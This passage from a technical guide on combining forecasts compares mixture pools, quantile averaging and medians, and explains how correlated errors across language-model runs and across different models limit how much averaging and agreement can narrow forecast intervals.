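| Members' root mean squared error | Gap between their centres | Coverage, one member | Coverage, mixture | Coverage, quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 97% | 94% |
| 3 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 2 | 73% | 81% | 76% |
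| 3 | 4 | 71% | 96% | 86% |

A mixture corrects overprecision only to the extent that the component forecasts differ. If two overprecise forecasts are identical, their mixture is equally overprecise.

Large disagreements also set a minimum on the members' combined error. Since M − D can't be negative, two forecasts that regularly differ by 6 must have a combined root mean squared error of at least 3, whatever the outcomes are. They therefore can't both be calibrated with standard deviations of 2.

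### How the two pools have performed

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared the mixture with the quantile average on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better when the mixture was underconfident, as expected, but also when the mixture was overconfident. A narrower forecast can score better even when the mixture is overconfident, because the score also depends on the shape of the distribution. In the example above, the quantile average has three times the mixture's density at 13, so it scores better when the true value falls between the two forecasts.

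*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reanalysed 49 studies of expert judgment in other fields, and its results are a reason to be cautious about averaging quantiles. In 28 of the studies, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was accurate. We would expect about two or three rejections if the hypothesis were true in every study. Weighting experts by their past performance instead led to only three rejections.

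Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing how to combine forecasts according to why they differ. In their simulated epidemics among 1,000 people, some models assumed that immunity lasts and others that it wanes. There can be at most 1,000 infections in a year if immunity lasts, but there could be 1,500 to 2,000 if it wanes. The quantile average put its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500, which was unlikely under either assumption. The mixture kept both possibilities and had the better CRPS for 84% of simulated outcomes.

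The models' forecasts of peak weekly cases differed mainly because they assumed different transmission rates. When the true rate was the average of the assumed rates, the differences were noise around the truth, and the quantile average did better for 71% of outcomes.

Experience with real epidemics also suggests that the answer depends on the members' overprecision. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that simple mixtures tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts. For longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where the models were more overconfident, a trimmed mixture did best. (Trimming drops the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value before averaging the rest.)

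These tests used forecasts from economists, other experts and epidemic models. No published study seems to have compared the two pools on numeric forecasts by language models, so a forecaster has to choose between them based on how overprecise the models are and how much they disagree.

### Recovering the tails from many runs

The perception-tunnel explanation holds that each run draws on only a random slice of the model's distribution. If this is right, neither pool makes full use of repeated runs, but Epstein and colleagues prove that a different rule would recover the true bounds. For a 90% interval, the forecaster asks the model for the interval many times, then takes the 5% quantile of all the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of all the upper bounds.

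To see why this works, suppose each slice holds 65% of the probability. If a slice starts at the very bottom of the distribution, its own 5% quantile is at level 0.05 × 0.65, or 3.25%, of the whole distribution. If it starts as high as possible, at the 35% level, its 5% quantile is at 38.25%. The lower bounds are therefore spread evenly between these two levels, and the value below which 5% of them fall is at

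$$3.25\% + 0.05 \times 35\% = 5\%.$$

The size of the slice cancels out, so the forecaster doesn't need to know it. The table shows what each method would give with very many runs if the whole distribution were normal and calibrated.

| Method | Coverage of a "90%" interval |
|---|---|
| One run | 58% |
| Average the runs' bounds | 62% |
| Mix the slices that the runs see | 70% |
| Take the outer quantiles of the bounds | 90% |

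The proof needs strong assumptions. Every run must draw on the same continuous distribution. The slices must be equally large and independent, with every position equally likely, and the model must compute its bounds exactly. Even then, the recovered quantiles are those of the model's distribution, not those of the outcome. If that distribution is too narrow, the recovered interval will also be too narrow, however many runs the forecaster uses.

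Epstein and colleagues did not test the rule on a model. The best available evidence comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, for which Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to Fermi questions from 15 openly available models. Part of each error was shared by all of a model's runs on a question, and the rest varied from run to run. The shared part made up a median of 91% of the variance on their main set of 529 questions, and 89% on 500 Science Olympiad questions from the same source as FermiEval's.

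Those shares don't refute the tunnel theory, which predicts about 94% for central estimates from 65% slices of a calibrated normal distribution. The spread between runs is harder to reconcile with it. The common errors had a standard deviation of 2.64 orders of magnitude, so with 65% slices the middle half of five answers should span about 0.8 orders of magnitude. The typical span was 0.21.

This test is not decisive because the models were small, gave single numbers instead of intervals, and ran at a temperature of 0.4, which reduces variation. But if a model's bounds vary as little as these answers did, an interval built from the outer quantiles of those bounds will hardly be wider than a single forecast's interval.

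### Why agreement is weak evidence

Two runs of the same model had errors with a correlation of 0.906 in this experiment. By the formula for repeated evidence, 30 such runs are worth

$$\frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.906} \approx 1.10$$

independent estimates. That would justify an interval about 5% narrower than one for a single run. If the forecaster treated the runs as independent, the interval would be 82% narrower. In practice, averaging 30 runs reduced the typical absolute error by only 1.7%.

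Runs of a model can agree and still be wrong, because they can all share a mistaken assumption. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, look for the factual questions on which a model's runs disagree. In their example of whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy, this method would miss the airline's cash position if every run made the same assumption about it. That assumption could be wrong even if the runs gave nearly identical probabilities.

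A forecaster can also change the amount of agreement without changing the accuracy. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of four models from 0.4 to 1.0, the spread of the models' answers more than quadrupled, but the error of the average barely changed. When each of five runs of a model received the others' answers and revised its own, the spread fell by 93%. The standard deviation of their shared error stayed at 2.64 orders of magnitude, so the consensus would not have justified a narrower interval.

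Different models are less alike, but their errors are still far from independent. On the same Fermi questions, errors in single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent estimates. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on their errors when they were more accurate or shared characteristics such as their developer. Better models may therefore provide even less independent evidence than the small ones in the Fermi experiment.

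When forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions, their errors can be highly correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated, because each error is the probability minus the outcome and they all face the same outcome. For example, if two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random between 0% and 100%, and half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.75. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions, and concludes that the three work like a single oracle with noise. A correlation that high means averaging the forecasts can remove only a small part of the error, but it doesn't show that the models reason alike.

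The same applies to numeric forecasts. Even forecasters with independent information will all get the silver deficit wrong if a mine closes unexpectedly. Their agreement can reduce epistemic uncertainty about the deficit, but not aleatory uncertainty.

### Which forecasts add the most

Aitchison and colleagues tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from one model, on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best team had two forecasts from a specially trained open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others. The researchers chose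 the best team on the same questions used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact gains may not recur.

Diversity helped here because the five models were about equally accurate. The models in the Fermi experiment differed more in accuracy, and none of 4,928 combinations was significantly better than repeated runs of the most accurate model. Similarly, in the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%.

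Repeated runs of one forecasting system can be more useful than the Fermi results suggest. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging ten forecasts was much better than relying on one, though the gains diminished after the first few. The median and a trimmed mean did about as well. Averaging may help more here because separate runs can find different articles, whereas the Fermi models all answered from the same prompt. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, giving each agent its own share of the evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence.

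#### Team size in the spring 2026 tournament

Metaculus repeated its comparison with the Pros for bot teams of different sizes, adding bots in order of rank. The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and the four-bot team scored highest, although the differences within that range could easily be noise. Scores fell after ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots. Teams of 30 or more were clearly worse than the small ones.

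The larger teams had to include weaker bots, so this result doesn't show that a large team of equally good forecasters would do badly. It is also weak evidence about width, because most of the questions were not numeric. On the numeric questions, the team forecast was a mixture, so a weak bot with a distant or very wide distribution widened it. A few bad forecasts barely affect the team's median on yes-or-no questions.

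The choice of pooling method matters when one forecast has a unit error. Suppose nine bots centre their silver forecasts on 135 million ounces and a tenth answers in tonnes, with a centre of 4,199. Averaging quantiles moves the centre of the pooled forecast to about 541, far from every member. A mixture leaves 90% of the probability where it was, which lowers the score by only about 11 points on the log scale that Metaculus uses, but its 95% quantile jumps to about 4,199. Taking the median of the ten forecasts at each quantile level avoids both problems. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that a median is also sharper than a mixture, and better calibrated if the members are independent and calibrated. The extra sharpness is a disadvantage if the members are overprecise.

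### Choosing a pool and correcting its width

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix unit errors and remove forecasts that answer a different question.
2. Pool the runs of each model first, then give each model one vote. Otherwise, thirty runs of one model will outweigh a single run of another.
3. Use a mixture if the forecasts rest on different assumptions that could each be true, such as a recession or continued growth. Average the quantiles if the forecasts differ only through noise, or take their median if some may contain gross errors.
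4. If there is a record of past questions, compare the pools' coverage and interval scores on it, and let the result overrule step 3.
5. Fit any correction to the pooled forecasts, not to the members.

When there is no track record, a mixture is the safer default for combining forecasts from a few different language models, because single models' intervals have usually been too narrow. The forecaster should still check the mixture's width against past errors, since models that share a mistake will produce a narrow mixture.

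A forecaster with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can use the variances to choose between pools. Suppose the members' stated variance averages 4 and the variance between their centres averages 1, so the mixture's variance is 5. If the pooled centre's squared error also averages 5, the mixture needs no correction. If it averages 4, the quantile average has the right variance. If it averages 10, even the mixture needs widening, by a factor of √(10/5), or about 1.4. When questions have different scales, the forecaster can divide each question's figures by the average stated variance on that question before averaging across questions.

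Widening each forecast before combining them can count the same uncertainty twice. In the earlier table, two forecasts with centres 4 apart and a root mean squared error of 3 gave a mixture whose 90% interval covered 96% of outcomes. If the forecaster had widened each forecast by a factor of 1.5, the right correction for one used alone, the mixture's 90% interval would cover 99%. Fitting the correction to the combined forecast avoids this, but that correction depends on how much the individual forecasts disagree, so the forecaster has to refit it after adding or dropping a model, or letting the models read each other's answers.
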